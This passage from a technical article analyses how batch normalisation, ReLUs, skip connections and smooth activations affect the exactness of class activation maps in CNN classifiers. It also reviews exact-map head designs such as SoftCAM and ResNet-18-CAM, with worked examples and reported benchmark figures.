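Folding helped most on DenseNet-121, where heatmaps made without it often concentrated on small groups of pixels that did not reflect what the network relied on. On ResNet-18, folding moved more relevance into the box but left the faithfulness score unchanged to two decimal places. Draelos and Carin reject this kind of overlap with the object as a measure of faithfulness. On EfficientNet-B0, folding made the α2β1 results worse on both measures.

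The benefit also depends on the settings of the LRP rules. Pahde and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of settings on a VGG-13, each with and without folding. For the early layers, the setting with the best faithfulness score depended strongly on whether they had folded the normalisation.

These figures cover every batch normalisation layer between the logit and the pixels, so they do not measure the hidden class bias of the last block. Folding does not change the network's function, so plain gradients stay the same.

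*Relevance-CAM*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, combines LRP with class activation maps by weighting each channel by its total relevance. On the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-50, the average drop in confidence was 21.53% for Relevance-CAM and 23.13% for Grad-CAM. Both methods ran on a network with batch normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Like LIFT-CAM, Relevance-CAM multiplies each channel's contribution by its feature map again, so the map's average generally does not equal the logit, even if the relevance sums to it.

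## ReLU and the skip connection in the last block

In the batch normalisation examples, the normalised values went straight into the pooling. ResNets and DenseNets put a ReLU in between, and a ResNet also adds the output of its previous block just before that ReLU. Only GAP and the linear layer come after the ReLU, so a class activation map made from the ReLU's output is exact, apart from the final bias. A map made from earlier values usually isn't exact, and the size of the error depends on the layer, the method and the image.

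### A ReLU before the pooling

The first image in the batch normalisation example had the normalised values 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 in its only channel, with a class weight of 2 and no final bias. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, which raises the channel's mean from 1 to 1.125 and the logit from 2 to 2.25.

The map from the values after the ReLU is 5, 3, 1, 0, which averages to 2.25. The map from the values just before the ReLU depends on the method. From here on, all Grad-CAM and HiResCAM values include a factor of $N$, the number of cells, so that an exact map averages to the logit.

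| Method | Feature values | Map | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM formula | After the ReLU | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.25 |
| CAM formula | Before the ReLU | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | Before the ReLU | 3.75, 2.25, 0.75, −0.75 | 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | Before the ReLU | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2.25 |

If the CAM formula uses the values from before the ReLU, it includes the −0.5 values that the ReLU then sets to zero. The resulting error varies by image. The second image had normalised values of 2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so its logit with the ReLU is 1.25, but the formula gives 0.5.

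HiResCAM gives the right answer because multiplying a ReLU's input by its slope gives the ReLU's output. The slope is 1 where the input is positive, which leaves the value unchanged, and 0 where the input is negative, which sets it to 0.

Grad-CAM averages these slopes over the channel. GAP normally makes this averaging harmless, but not one step before the pooling. In the first image, three of the four cells are on, so the channel's weight falls from 2 to 1.5. In the second image, only one cell is on, so the weight falls to 0.5 and the map averages 0.125, while the logit is 1.25.

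The fourth cell of the first image shows the problem most clearly. Setting its normalised value to zero never changes the logit, whatever the other cells contain, so its Shapley value is zero, but Grad-CAM gives it −0.75. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) uses the term "dummy axiom" for the rule that such a cell should get zero, and points out that Grad-CAM can violate it when gradients vary across the grid.

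Cai argues for averaging anyway, on the grounds that one weight per channel preserves more of the image's layout. Gradients in a deep network can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably keep that layout. This may justify averaging at layers far from the output, but it is a weak reason here because each channel's gradient takes only two values, and both are correct.

The ReLU before the pooling acts on each cell separately, so it still allows an exact map, computed from the feature values that enter the pooling. ReLUs in a hidden layer after the pooling rule out an exact map because they make cells interact.

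### An offset and a ReLU together

Without a ReLU, a map made from the last convolution's output misses the same amount for every image, provided that it includes the normalisation's scale. The ReLU changes this. HiResCAM multiplies each convolution output by the class weight and the scale (2 × 0.5 = 1) where the ReLU is on, and by zero where it is off:

| | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
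| Convolution output | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 3, −3, −3, −3 |
| After normalisation and ReLU | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Logit | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| HiResCAM map from the convolution output | 3, 1, −1, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean of that map | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Missing from that map | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both maps have a mean of 0.75, although the logits differ by 1. The offset of 1 still adds 2 to the exact map in each cell that is on, but the ReLU removes it from the cells that are off. If $f_k$ is the share of cells in which channel $k$ is on, the missing amount is

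$$\sum_k w_k^c\,o_k\,f_k$$

plus the final bias. Without the ReLU, every $f_k$ would be 1 and the sum would be the hidden class bias from the previous section. With it, the error varies between images and between cells. No single correction per class can repair it.

The map also fails the deletion test. Setting the convolution output to zero in the first cell lowers the logit by 0.75, matching its map entry of 3. In the fourth cell, changing the output from −3 to 0 raises the normalised value from −0.5 to 1, which activates the cell and raises the logit by 0.5, although its map entry of 0 implies no change.

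In a network without a skip connection, folding the normalisation into the convolution restores the HiResCAM map of 5, 3, 1, 0. The CAM formula and Grad-CAM still need the values after the ReLU.

Another remedy is to average the gradient over many points instead of taking it at one. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* adapts a method called integrated gradients to feature maps. The method averages the gradients along a straight line from a background signal, commonly zero, to the actual features, then multiplies this average by the total change in each cell. In the example, this accounts for the point at which the fourth cell switches off. The map for the first image becomes 3, 1, −1, −2, with a mean of 0.25, and the map for the second becomes 3, −2, −2, −2, with a mean of −0.75. Each mean is now exactly 2 below the image's logit, and 2 is the logit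 that the network would give if every convolution output were zero. The map is again exact up to a constant, but it requires many gradient calculations, while using the values after the ReLU requires none.

### The leftover term in XGrad-CAM's analysis

Fu and colleagues derived the missing amount in a more general form when they designed XGrad-CAM. For a network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* proves that the class score equals the sum of gradient times activation at any chosen layer, plus a leftover:

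$$\epsilon=\sum_j \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial u_j}\,b_j$$

Here $j$ runs over all units in the later layers, and $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$. FullGrad adds the same bias terms, and each term is zero when its unit is off. In the example, the batch normalisation offset acts as a bias of 1 in every cell. The gradient is 0.5 in each cell that is on, so the leftover is 1.5 for the first image and 0.5 for the second.

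XGrad-CAM omits this term when computing its channel weights. To justify that, Fu and colleagues measured the term as a share of the class score on 1,000 images, in the last spatial layers of five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101. The average share was small in all five. It was large in shallow layers, which have many more biases after them.

They also measured the difference between each map's total and the class score on VGG-16, again as a share of the score. This error was 30.3% for Grad-CAM, 14.5% for Ablation-CAM and 5.1% for XGrad-CAM. XGrad-CAM's weights make its map add up to the sum of gradient times activation, so its 5.1% error is the average size of the leftover, the difference between that sum and the score. Most of Grad-CAM's error must therefore come from averaging the gradients.

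The small leftover on ResNet-101 is not evidence that a map can safely be taken from the last convolution. Fu and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM agree on the last spatial layer of such a network, a result that holds when the features go straight into the pooling. The leftover at that point is only the final bias, but at the last convolution it also contains the offsets of the last batch normalisation.

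XGrad-CAM has another problem when applied before a ReLU, because its weight formula divides by the sum of the channel's activations. Fu and colleagues note that the chosen layer has usually been through a ReLU, so its values are never negative and the sum is positive for any active channel. Before the ReLU, convolution outputs can have either sign. In the first image they are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to zero, so the XGrad-CAM weight is undefined. A sum close to zero causes almost as much trouble, because it gives the channel a very large weight that far outweighs the others.

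### What arrives by the skip connection

In a ResNet, the last convolution supplies only part of what the network pools. If $r_k(x,y)$ is the value that arrives by the skip connection, the pooled feature map is

$$A_k(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k\,u_k(x,y)+o_k+r_k(x,y)\big)$$

The previous block also ends in a ReLU, so $r_k$ is never negative in the last block of a standard ResNet.

Suppose that the skip connection adds 2 to the fourth cell of the first image and nothing to the others. The sums are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. All four are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the logit is 3. HiResCAM gives these maps at successive points in the block:

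| Feature values taken after | Map | Mean | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolution | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Batch normalisation | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Skip connection | 5, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU | 5, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 |

The map at the last convolution leaves out 2 from the offset and 1 from the skip connection, and its mean is zero. Its individual cells are also misleading. The fourth cell has the lowest value in this map, −3, but is tied for the second highest in the exact map. The skip connection can also change a cell's entry in this map, even though the map leaves out the skip connection's contribution. Without the skip connection, the ReLU would be off in the fourth cell, and that cell's entry would be 0 instead of −3.

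Neither folding nor integrated gradients can recover this part. Folding moves the offset into the convolution, but the skip connection still bypasses the convolution. With integrated gradients, the missing amount is the logit that remains when the convolution outputs are zero, and this now depends on the previous block's output. Fu and colleagues' equation also needs an extra term for the skip connection, because their proof goes layer by layer and assumes that everything passes through the chosen layer.

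HiResCAM's guarantee for the last convolutional layer does not apply when a ReLU and a skip connection follow that layer, because the proof by Draelos and Carin assumes that nothing comes between the layer's feature maps and the final layer's weights. For a ResNet, the feature maps that fit the proof are the output of the whole last block, which in PyTorch's version is the output of the stage named layer4.

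### DenseNet and its last convolution

A DenseNet appends each layer's output channels to the existing ones instead of adding them to earlier values, and later layers receive all of these channels. In DenseNet-201, the final pooling covers 1,920 channels, and the last convolution produces 32 of them. A map made at that convolution therefore leaves out the other 1,888 channels, or about 98%, regardless of the method.

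The final batch normalisation layer, called norm5 in PyTorch, covers all 1,920 channels, and the network applies a ReLU to its output before pooling. PyTorch's code calls this ReLU as a function, so a printed list of the layers omits it and shows norm5 as the last layer before the classifier. To get the exact map from norm5, the user has to set the negative values in its output to zero and then apply the CAM formula. HiResCAM on the unmodified output gives the same result.

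Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how much this choice of layer matters on real images by testing whether heatmaps for different classes differ. For each network, they drew 1,000 ImageNet validation images and kept those it classified correctly. For each remaining image, they made maps for the network's two most probable classes and computed how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if a statistical test put the median overlap below 50%.

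At the last convolution of DenseNet-201, all six methods in the comparison passed. At norm5, Score-CAM and CASE, the paper's own method, passed, while Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM failed. CASE takes the gradient for a class and removes the part it shares with the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it.

Williamson and colleagues conclude that the last convolution contains compact, selective features and that norm5 blurs the differences between classes. As evidence, they count the active channels, defined as those whose mean exceeds 0.001. On average, fewer than 20 channels were active at the convolution, which they describe as extremely sparse, and about 1,050 at norm5, where they describe nearly all channels as active.

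The large gap between these counts may mostly reflect how many channels each layer has. Twenty of 32 channels is 63%, and 1,050 of 1,920 is 55%. A count slightly under 20 would make the two shares about equal. Layer size may also explain most of the gap with the final layers of other networks, which activate several hundred channels but also have many more in total.

The maps at norm5 also overlap more for a simpler reason, which is that the two most probable classes are often similar and much of the same evidence supports both. In the earlier example with a dog and a cat, both exact maps peak in the top left cell because the features there raise both scores. Heavy overlap therefore doesn't mean that either map is wrong. A map of only 32 channels omits most of the evidence the classes share and most of the evidence that separates them.

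The paper's results for ResNet-50 fit this view. Grad-CAM failed the overlap test and CASE passed. But when Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest in each image, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.136 with Grad-CAM and 0.141 with CASE, a difference that was not statistically significant. Grad-CAM's pixels mattered about as much to the prediction as CASE's, even though they were similar for both classes. The difference between two exact maps shows why the network chose one class over another, without discarding 98% of the channels.

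### Functions that bend instead of switching

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function. EfficientNet, for instance, uses the SiLU after its last convolution and normalisation. The SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, and the GELU, common in transformers, multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than the input:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z),\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$$

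For large positive inputs both functions return nearly the input, and for large negative inputs nearly zero. In between, the slope changes gradually. Multiplying the input by the slope therefore no longer gives the function's output. For the SiLU, the result is

$$z\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}'(z)=\mathrm{SiLU}(z)+z^2\,\sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

and the last term is positive for every input except zero. The GELU has a similar extra term, $z^2$ times the density of the normal distribution.

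Gradient times input reproduces a function's output only if doubling the input always doubles the output. This is true of the ReLU, and of the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small fixed number instead of setting them to zero. It isn't true of the SiLU, which returns 0.73 for an input of 1 and 1.76 for an input of 2. It also isn't true of the ELU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces a negative value $z$ with $e^z-1$.

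The table applies each function to the normalised values 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with a class weight of 2:

| Function | Logit | HiResCAM before the function | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| ELU | 2.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| GELU | 2.04 | 2.33 | 0.29 |
| SiLU | 1.83 | 2.28 | 0.45 |

So HiResCAM also needs the values after the function in these networks. Made from those values, the map is exact whatever the function is.

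This can also matter outside image benchmarks. In *Functional ultrasound imaging combined with machine learning for whole-brain analysis*, Deighton, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish mice given the drug MK-801 from mice given saline. The network has four convolutional layers with ELUs, followed by GAP and one linear layer. They used XGrad-CAM at the final convolutional layer to find the brain regions that the drug affects.

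If the maps come from the values after the ELU, XGrad-CAM reduces to the ordinary CAM and the map is exact up to the final bias. If they come from the convolution's direct output, the gradients vary between cells, and dividing by the sum of the activations can go wrong. The phrase "final convolutional layer" could mean either. Deighton and colleagues checked the highlighted regions separately and found that the drug significantly reduced blood volume there. This supports their biological conclusion whichever values they used, but it does not show which kind of map they had.

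### What a value of zero means

The last ReLU also affects how to interpret an exact map. After it, no feature is negative, and a zero means that the channel did not respond in that cell. The sign of any nonzero map entry therefore comes from the class weights. A positive entry means that the cell contains features that raise the class score, and a cell where no channel responds has an entry of zero.

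If a network pools values that can be negative, a negative feature times a negative weight also counts as positive evidence. If a second class has a weight of −1 for the channel in the example, its map for the first image without the ReLU is −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5. The only evidence for this class is in the fourth cell, where the channel's value is lowest. This map correctly describes the calculation in a network without a last ReLU, but few viewers would guess that a bright spot can mark a weak response.

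In a network with a final ReLU, the same bright spot is an error. The exact map for the second class is then −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0, so nothing in the image supports that class. But a user who takes the values before the ReLU and displays only the positive ones sees a single highlight in the fourth cell, whose value the ReLU sets to zero.

The smooth functions allow negative features but limit how negative they can be. The SiLU never goes below about −0.28 and the GELU never below about −0.17, so negative features can contribute only a little per channel. The ELU goes down to −1. In the network of Deighton and colleagues, a highlight can therefore partly reflect a pattern that is missing from a region of the brain.

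Without a ReLU, even the position of zero is arbitrary. If we add 0.5 to every normalised value and lower the final bias by 1, the logit stays the same for every image. In the first image, the normalised values become 3, 2, 1, 0, and the map changes from 5, 3, 1, −1 to 6, 4, 2, 0. The fourth cell, which counted against the class, is now neutral. With a ReLU after the normalisation, the same shift would change which cells the ReLU sets to zero, and therefore the network's predictions. The ReLU thus fixes the zero point at a threshold learned in training. In the example, this threshold corresponds to a convolution output of −2, and the network treats all lower outputs alike.

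This fixed zero has a drawback when the absence of a feature is informative. Suppose a channel responds to stripes and has a negative weight for the class "horse". In a picture of a zebra, the striped cells lower the horse score, and the map shows where. In a picture of a horse, the lack of stripes is a good reason to prefer "horse" to "zebra", but the map for "horse" can't show this because the channel is zero everywhere and contributes nothing to it.

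## Rebuilding the final block so that the map averages to the logit

Only operations between a class activation map and the logit can stop the map from averaging to the logit. Making the map exact therefore means rebuilding the end of the network so that averaging is the only operation between them. The last ReLU limits what the map can show, but it comes before the map, so it does not stop the map from averaging to the logit.

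### The construction

The rebuilt head has five steps:

1. Take the last feature tensor, the stack of all the feature maps that the network would otherwise pool. In a ResNet this is the output of the whole last block, and in a DenseNet it is the output of the ReLU after norm5.
2. Apply a class-evidence layer, a 1×1 convolution with one filter per class and no bias. It produces one map per class.
3. Leave these maps as they are, with no normalisation or ReLU after them.
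4. Average each map over its cells.
5. Use the averages as the logits, both in training and for predictions.

With $w_k^c$ for the weights of the class-evidence layer, this gives

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y),\qquad s_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}M_c(x,y)$$

The rebuilt block uses the same formulas as GAP and one linear layer without a bias, but in a different order. The network produces the maps on the way to the logits, so nobody has to pick the right feature maps afterwards. *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023) reorders the layers because its method works on the maps while the network runs.

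Step 3 is slightly stricter than it has to be. With a ReLU after the class-evidence layer, the map 8, 0, −2, −2 becomes 8, 0, 0, 0 and the logit rises from 1 to 2. The new map is still exact, since it averages to the new logit and each entry depends on its own cell. But it no longer shows the evidence against the class, and no logit can fall below zero. Batch normalisation in that position would reintroduce a bias by adding a fixed offset per class.

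### What has to go and what can stay

For the map to average exactly to the logit, the network can't keep anything that comes between the two. In most networks this means removing only the final bias, but some also have hidden layers or a normalisation layer after the pooling. Batch normalisation, ReLUs and skip connections can stay if they come before the class-evidence layer, because they only determine the feature values that reach it.

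Some changes need no retraining because they leave the network's function as it was, but the others alter the function, so the weights have to be retrained.

| Change | Same function? | Needed for an exact map? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the linear layer's weights into a 1×1 convolution | Yes | No, but the maps then come with every prediction |
| Fold batch normalisation into the convolution before it | Yes | No |
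| Add the final bias after the averaging | Yes | No, and the map is exact only up to a constant |
| Drop the final bias | No | Yes |
| Remove hidden layers after the pooling, or move them before it | No | Yes |
| Replace VGG's fully connected layers with layers that act on each cell | No | Yes |
| Drop the last batch normalisation | No | No |
| Drop the last ReLU | No | No |

Copying the trained weights is the only way to swap the order without changing the function, as *Multi-view Feature Augmentation with Adaptive Class Activation Mapping* (2022) proves.

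Dropping the last batch normalisation does not limit what the network can compute, provided that the convolution before it gets a bias. Any harm would come from training without the layer. Dropping the last ReLU is a bigger loss because it would effectively remove a layer of depth, and it would not make the map more exact. In a ResNet-50, the last convolution is a 1×1 convolution that turns 512 channels into 2,048. Without a ReLU after it, everything from there to the logit is linear apart from fixed offsets. The convolution's roughly one million weights then merge with those of the classifier, and a single linear layer on the 512 channels could replace the pair.

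### Hidden layers that act on one cell at a time

Hidden layers after the pooling make cells interact, so no exact map exists. The same layers do no harm before the pooling if they work on each cell separately, as a stack of 1×1 convolutions and ReLUs does. Let $h_c$ be the function that such a stack computes for class $c$ from the features of one cell. The logit is

$$s_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}h_c\big(A_1(x,y),A_2(x,y),\dots\big)$$

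However complicated $h_c$ is, each term uses only its own cell, and the terms average to the logit.

In the earlier example, one channel has the values 6, 6, 0, 0 and a hidden unit has a bias of −2. When the unit comes after the pooling, the logit is 1, and zeroing one active cell lowers it by 1, as does zeroing both. If the unit acts on each cell before the pooling, the map is 4, 4, 0, 0 and the logit is 2. Zeroing one active cell then lowers the logit by 1, and zeroing both lowers it by 2. Moving the unit also changes the logit from 1 to 2, which is why moving a hidden layer calls for retraining.

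Biases inside the hidden layers can make such a map harder to read. With a bias of +1 instead of −2, the map is 7, 7, 1, 1, where the 1s belong to the two empty cells. Zeroing the first cell lowers the logit by (7 − 1)/4, so a viewer should compare each entry with the value an empty cell gets, which is the same for every image.

Reordering the layers is not enough for VGG-16, because its first fully connected layer has separate weights for 512 channels at each of 49 cells, or 25,088 inputs. A 1×1 convolution receives only the 512 channels of a single cell, so it cannot hold those weights.

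### A check for every image

For each image and class, subtracting the mean of the map from the logit should give zero up to rounding error. Single-precision numbers hold about seven significant digits, so a logit around 10 should agree with the map's mean to several decimal places. Half-precision numbers hold about three, so differences around 0.01 are normal.

Comparing the map's average with the logit is useful when the logit comes from the output used for the prediction and the map comes from the program that draws the heatmap. Otherwise the check may be circular, since the rebuilt network computes its logits as averages of the maps. With separate sources, the check catches a bias that someone added later or a map from the wrong layer. The pattern of the differences over a few dozen images helps identify the cause.

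| Logit minus mean of the map | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every image, different between classes | Final bias, or a map from before batch normalisation with no ReLU in between | Report the constant beside the map, or retrain without a final bias; take the map after the normalisation |
| Same for every class, different between images | The program compares the map with log-probabilities | Use the values before the softmax |
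| Logit is a fixed multiple of the mean | A sum in place of an average, or a later step that rescales all logits | Divide by the number of cells, or undo the rescaling |
| Never negative, often positive | A ReLU or max pooling after the class-evidence layer | Take the map after the ReLU; replace max pooling with averaging |
| Never positive, often negative | The program set negative entries to zero before averaging | Average the signed map |
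| Varies with image and class, with either sign | A map from before the last ReLU or skip connection, or hidden layers or normalisation after the pooling | Take the features later, or rebuild the head |
| Zero, but the logit changes with the other images in the batch | Batch normalisation in training mode | Switch to evaluation mode |
| Zero, but zeroing a cell's features does not change the logit by $M_c(x,y)/N$ | A bias or offset inside the entries, or entries that depend on other cells | Separate the constant, or rebuild the head |

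The last two rows need separate tests, because a map can have the right mean and still be wrong. The tests involve running a few images both alone and in a batch, and then zeroing the features of single cells.

### SoftCAM

SoftCAM uses a class-evidence layer in two standard networks for medical images. Berens described it in 2025, and Djoumessi and Berens (2026) published it as *SoftCAM*. In a ResNet-50, a 1×1 convolution replaces the linear layer, and the averaging comes after it. In a VGG-16, a stack of 1×1 convolutions replaces the fully connected layers. Berens calls these layers equivalent and says that they keep the number of weights, but this cannot hold for VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which has 25,088 inputs. The paper also does not state whether the class-evidence layer has a bias. PyTorch's convolutions have one by default, and with a bias the maps are exact only up to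 a constant.

Berens started from networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on three tasks:

- **Fundus photographs** of the back of the eye: 45,923 images, with or without diabetic retinopathy. Clinicians had marked the lesions in 65 of them.
- **OCT scans**, which show the retina in cross-section: 34,962 images, either normal or with deposits called drusen. Clinicians had marked the drusen in 40 scans.
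- **Chest X-rays**: 14,863 images, either normal or with pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas.

Because the maps are part of the network, training can act on them directly. Berens adds two penalties to the usual loss. The lasso penalty grows with the absolute values of all map entries, and the ridge penalty usually grows with their squares. (The printed formula takes a norm of each single entry, which would equal its absolute value, but the description fits the usual ridge penalty.)

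How these penalties act follows from the map's fixed mean. Three maps on a 2×2 grid, all with a logit of 1, show the difference:

| Map | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, −2, −2 | 12 | 72 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |

For a given logit, the lasso discourages positive and negative entries that cancel out, but the penalty is the same whether the evidence is in one cell or spread over four. The ridge penalty is lower when the evidence is spread out. Both also pull the logits towards zero, so they tend to make the network less confident. One of Berens's measurements fits this account of the lasso. On fundus images with disease, the average share of positive entries in the ResNet's maps rose from 0.28 to 0.55 with the lasso, although its purpose was to make the maps sparser.

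Accuracy barely changed on most tasks:

| Network | Fundus | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.899 | 0.994 | 0.953 |
| ResNet-50, SoftCAM without penalty | 0.899 | 0.994 | 0.942 |
| ResNet-50, SoftCAM with lasso | 0.895 | 0.996 | 0.941 |
| VGG-16 | 0.907 | 0.994 | 0.952 |
| VGG-16, SoftCAM without penalty | 0.915 | 0.994 | 0.957 |
| VGG-16, SoftCAM with lasso | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.953 |

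Without a penalty, the largest change in accuracy is the ResNet's drop of 0.011 on chest X-rays, or about 25 of the roughly 2,200 test images. The unpenalised ResNet can compute the same functions as before (apart from a constant per class, if the bias is gone), so the new head can't have caused the drop by limiting the network. Chance differences in training are a more likely cause. If they can change accuracy by a percentage point, the VGG's gains of 0.008 and 0.005 are also too small to attribute to the head.

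### Localisation and patch removal

To compare maps, Berens enlarged each one to the size of the image and divided it into 33×33-pixel patches. Localisation precision is the share of the 15 highest-ranked patches that overlap with the clinicians' marks. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as the top-ranked patches are removed, so lower is better. The table gives precision first and the deletion score second. Guided Backpropagation, one of the five comparison methods, traces the score back to individual pixels and passes on only positive gradients.

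| Network and task | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | SoftCAM without penalty | SoftCAM with lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fundus | 0.37 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, OCT | 0.15 / 0.84 | 0.36 / 0.80 | 0.46 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, X-ray | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.98 | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.95 |
| VGG-16, fundus | 0.65 / 0.79 | 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.78 |
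| VGG-16, OCT | 0.15 / 0.77 | 0.36 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.66 |
| VGG-16, X-ray | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.66 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.90 |

With the lasso, SoftCAM had the highest precision for the ResNet on all three tasks, by a wide margin on OCT scans. But on fundus images, both versions of SoftCAM had the worst deletion scores of all seven methods for the ResNet. Guided Backpropagation had the best, and also had the best for the VGG on fundus images and OCT scans. On X-rays, SoftCAM's precision for the VGG was lower with the lasso than without it, and Score-CAM matched the unpenalised version at 0.74.

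For chest X-rays, Berens also measured the share of a map's positive total that lies inside the box (activation precision) and the average positive value inside the box (activation sensitivity):

| Method | ResNet-50: precision | ResNet-50: sensitivity | VGG-16: precision | VGG-16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.252 | 0.373 | 0.260 |
| Score-CAM | 0.470 | 0.318 | 0.403 | 0.303 |
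| SoftCAM without penalty | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.461 | 0.355 |
| SoftCAM with ridge | 0.440 | 0.316 | 0.412 | 0.396 |
| SoftCAM with lasso | 0.654 | 0.182 | 0.519 | 0.320 |

The lasso gave the most precise maps and the ridge penalty gave broader ones, as expected from the arithmetic. For the ResNet, Score-CAM did slightly better than the ridge version on sensitivity.

Berens repeated the deletion test with five grades of retinopathy and four retinal conditions. The lasso version had the best score in three of the four combinations of network and task. The exception was the VGG on fundus images, where LayerCAM scored 0.869 and the lasso version 0.882. SoftCAM without a penalty had the worst score of all methods for the ResNet on OCT scans, at 0.825 compared with 0.815 for Grad-CAM.

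### What explains SoftCAM's gains

For a ResNet, replacing the pooling and the linear layer can't be what improves SoftCAM's explanations, although its name and description suggest that it is. SoftCAM still averages, but one step later, so without a penalty it computes the same kind of function as GAP and a linear layer. The ordinary ResNet has a class activation map that is just as exact, and Grad-CAM on the pooled features gives the same heatmap. Berens's comparison omits plain CAM, but Grad-CAM can stand in for it.

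As the algebra predicts, Grad-CAM on the ordinary ResNet and SoftCAM without a penalty score almost the same on chest X-rays, differing by 0.001 on both box measures. Their localisation precision on fundus images is also close, at 0.37 and 0.40.

The OCT scans are the exception, with 0.15 for Grad-CAM and 0.46 for SoftCAM. Part of this gap may be an error in the table, because all five comparison methods have the same localisation precision on these scans for the VGG as for the ResNet (0.12, 0.11, 0.15, 0.36 and 0.30). Two different networks are very unlikely to produce five identical pairs, so one column may be a copy of the other. The gap could also come from chance differences in training, or from computing the Grad-CAM map at the last convolution instead of at the block's output.

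Most of the remaining gain for the ResNet comes from the lasso, which raised precision on OCT scans from 0.46 to 0.86. The lasso does not depend on the new head either. The class-evidence layer makes it convenient to apply, but a training program could get the same effect by computing an ordinary ResNet's CAM from its linear weights at every step and penalising that map.

The deletion scores are harder to interpret because Berens tested the comparison methods on the ordinary networks and SoftCAM's maps on the rebuilt ones. A network trained with a penalty on its maps may lose confidence faster when any patches are deleted, regardless of which map ranked them. Running the same random deletions on both networks would show how much of the difference in scores this effect accounts for.

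Rebuilding the VGG does change the function it computes. The ordinary VGG has no exact map because it has hidden layers that make cells interact, while the rebuilt one does have an exact map. The new head may therefore partly explain the rebuilt VGG's higher activation precision on X-rays without any penalty (0.461 against 0.373 for Grad-CAM). However, the comparison is between two separately trained networks, and activation precision measures overlap with the disease rather than faithfulness to the network.

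### ResNet-18-CAM and a bias of zero

García-Peraza-Herrera, Everson and colleagues (2021), in *Intrapapillary Capillary Loop Classification in Magnification Endoscopy*, built a network for detecting early oesophageal cancer in magnified video frames, with a head that meets all five conditions. They started with a ResNet-18 that had an extra layer of 1,000 units between the pooling and the class scores. They removed that layer, set the bias of the class scores to zero and moved the averaging to the end. The resulting network, ResNet-18-CAM, produces an exact 8×8 map for each class.

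They tested both networks on 67,742 frames from 114 patients, divided in five different ways into training and test patients:

| Network | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 90.0% | 77.2% | 92.8% | 66.8% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-18-CAM | 95.9% | 93.1% | 78.8% | 93.8% | 77.6% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose in every split, by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but the fifth split accounts for most of that gain. Without it, the average gain is 1.7 points. Each split has only 12 test patients, so one difficult patient can change the result a lot. García-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues fairly describe the two networks as comparable.

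The experiment removes the extra layer and the bias together, so it cannot separate their effects. The paper's formula has no ReLU between the extra layer and the class scores. If the network had none either, the extra layer and the one after it were equivalent to a single linear step plus a constant, and removing one of them did not reduce what the head could compute.

An 8×8 grid is too coarse to show the small blood vessels that doctors examine in these images. A second version therefore has a class-evidence layer at each of five resolutions, and the logit is the sum of the five averages:

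$$s_c=\sum_{t=1}^{5}\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{x,y}M_{c,t}(x,y)$$

Here $t$ indexes the resolutions and $N_t$ is the number of cells at each. The five maps together account for the whole logit. Average accuracy was 91.7%, although accuracy was lower than ResNet-18-CAM's in the first two splits. For display, García-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues set the negative entries to zero, so the heatmaps doctors see no longer add up to the logit.

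### Aubreville's two-branch network

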